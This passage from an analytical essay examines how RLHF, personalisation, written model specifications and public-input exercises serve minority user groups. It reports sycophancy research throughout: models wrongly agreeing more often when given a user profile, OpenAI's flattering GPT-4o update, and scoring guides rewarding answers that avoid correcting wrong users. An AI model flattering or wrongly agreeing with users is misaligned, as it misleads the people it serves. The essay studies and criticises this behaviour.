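Weighting the data to match the population perfectly still gives little influence to a group that is a small part of that population. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what a group wants, and that the shortfall grows as the group's tastes become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. The paper proposes training several reward models, then improving the chat model for whichever group it currently serves worst.

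The method assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeats. This requires no information about anyone's age or nationality. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four repetitions. Each step of training the chat model then finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

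GPT-4 played the users and also judged the results. In one experiment, the trained models beat the starting model this often:

| Training | First group's taste | Second group's taste |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF is best compared with the first row, because it also appears to have learned from groups of equal size. The researchers therefore didn't establish whether it could identify and protect a minority of one in eleven. They also used only 50 test instructions, so a difference of a point or two means little.

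MaxMin-RLHF did not leave the first group worse off here, but that depends on how much the groups' tastes conflict. In another of the experiments, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. When tastes are directly opposed, as with the chatty and terse users in the earlier example, at least one group has to get less of what it wants.

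It is also hard to identify the worst-served group, because preference data determine only the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives two answers scores of 1 and 2 predicts the same choices as one that gives them 101 and 102, but a group with the first model would look badly served and a group with the second very well served. A developer has to choose a common baseline, such as each group's reward from the previous version, and that choice can decide whom the method protects. Like distributionally robust optimisation, the method could also protect the wrong people, such as Williams and colleagues' simulated users who rewarded harmful advice.

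Each additional group also needs its own reward model and enough data to train it. *MPO* (2025) cites "notable practical limitations" of MaxMin-RLHF and proposes combining preferences after training instead.

### A different assistant for each user

Personalisation avoids the need for a single compromise. If an assistant remembers that one person likes brief answers and another likes conversation, it can give each what they prefer. The default still matters for people with no history. Occasional users, who influence training least, would also benefit least from personalisation because the assistant would have little history to learn from.

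Personalisation can also worsen a model habit that serves people badly, such as undue agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to draw out this habit. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message made the models wrongly agree 6.97 percentage points more often. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

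These profiles were synthetic, and each model answered only once. In a real product, a profile might record that a user responds well to reassurance. The assistant would then reassure them more, and the next profile update would have more evidence that they respond well to it. This loop doesn't require retraining, so a developer who looked for it by comparing model versions would miss it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's profile, or summarising it differently, when the user needs correcting. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its rules for ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model may pick up a user's preferred tone from hints, but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly told to. A user who wants one-sided arguments has to ask for them, and so knows that the answers are one-sided.

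### Written standards

Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the company's Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. In the Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though the company itself decides which time on the site is beneficial.

A written standard can correct for a skewed user base only if it stays the same when users' signals change, but OpenAI revises the Spec as it learns about users' preferences. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI changes either the model or the Spec. If users liked a gradual increase in warmth, OpenAI could therefore revise the Spec to match. Outsiders could at least see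 the new wording, because OpenAI publishes each version. Since March 2026 it has also published tests for compliance with the Spec, which make it easier to notice when a model departs from rules that haven't changed.

In April 2025, OpenAI launched a flattering update to GPT-4o because users approved of it, even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Afterwards, the company promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was testers' judgment. The clearest proof that this rule works would be OpenAI withholding a model that users preferred. OpenAI also planned an early testing phase for users who volunteer to give feedback, but those volunteers would be another self-selected sample.

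Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses written principles in training. A model compares answers according to instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices replace some human ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the unexplained choices of crowdworkers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or three Chinese developers, so the public has nothing comparable to debate for those models.

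Principles can also have unintended effects when they are turned into training signals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus turn desirable values into scoring guides for a model acting as judge. The guide for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on guides for 20 values and on guides for the opposite of each. Undue agreement appeared in 39.9% of answers with the guides for the values, 36.9% with the guides for their opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral guide. The researchers had picked values likely to increase undue agreement, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. Still, a developer who used no thumbs-up data could make a model more flattering by training it on a rule about being supportive.

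### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public to help write the rules for their models. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the best-documented exercise, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot that included them produced poor data. This probably excluded many of the people whose views developers can't learn from usage data.

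Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals for how a chatbot should behave. Software sorted them into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each proposal, the researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement, and they kept proposals that scored at least about 0.723. A proposal with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. If one group contained 90% of the participants, a proposal with 95% support in that group and 40% in the other would score 0.38, despite almost 90% support overall. The score therefore doesn't depend on the size of each group, which protects a minority large and distinct enough for the software to detect, but smaller minorities inside either group can still lose every vote.

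The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own at the time. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including human feedback on helpfulness. The two models did equally well on mathematics and language tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

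However, the public's model scored two to three points lower for every political group on Santurkar and colleagues' measure of how well a model matches Americans' opinions. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, and an assistant that doesn't give opinions can't match theirs. The measure and the exercise reflect different meanings of representation, which conflicted here.

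OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four answers to each of several sensitive prompts. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches people's preferences, because GPT-5 had already been trained on human preferences and may have relied on them where the rules were vague. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

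OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one adopted change, which clarifies that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the tailored political content because of the risk of mass political targeting, and postponed the erotica until it had better safeguards. Participants had judged single answers without considering such risks, so overruling them was defensible. But OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it reported no test of whether the new wording changed a model's behaviour.

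*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that people in such projects provide input but have no power over the final model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises nearly the opposite concern about Collective Constitutional AI, that principles most participants chose would bind users who disagree with them. Both criticisms have force, and a binding vote would give participants the power they lack but make the problem for dissenting users worse.

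The largest successor so far asks about AI in general rather than a model's character. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, including people who don't use AI, and weighted the responses to match the census. The 6% who used AI daily for both work and personal life were more often young, male and university-educated, and they worried less about every harm the survey listed. But 74% of them wanted government involvement in AI, compared with 71% of the public. A developer who relied on this group would therefore underestimate the public's worries but estimate its support for government involvement fairly accurately. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey but has not announced any link between the results and Claude's training. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

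### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders can't currently tell whether any of these remedies is needed or working, because the relevant figures are private. For each release, a developer could publish:

| Measurement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Each group's share of users, messages and training signals, before and after filtering and weighting | How far the data differ from the target population |
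| Answers from versions trained with and without users' signals | How much those signals change the model |
| Tone, length and undue agreement on a fixed set of prompts | Whether the default character has moved |
| Retention and use by group, compared with users randomly kept on the old version | Whether the new character drives some people away |
| Repeated blind choices between the same answers by the same people | Whether users' tastes have changed |
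| Blind choices by a random sample of the target population, including non-users | Whom the character suits |

Average retention can hide a change in the mix of users. Suppose 60% of an assistant's users like chatty answers and 40% like terse ones, and a chattier release keeps 95% of the first group and 90% of the second. Overall retention is 93%, the same as if both groups had left at equal rates. The terse group's share has fallen from 40% to 38.7%, which shows up only when each group is measured separately.

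Age and country would be poor proxies for taste, since people of every age like terse answers. A developer could ask a random sample of users which style they prefer before the release, then track whether they keep using the model afterwards. Companies keep their retention figures private, but they could publish only the difference in retention between each group and its control group, leaving out any group so small that its members could be identified.

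A clear pattern of departures wouldn't prove that the departures shaped the next model. To test this, the developer could again compare models trained on unweighted and weighted signals, this time weighting each group back to its share before the previous release. If the weighted version is noticeably terser, the departures changed the model's character.
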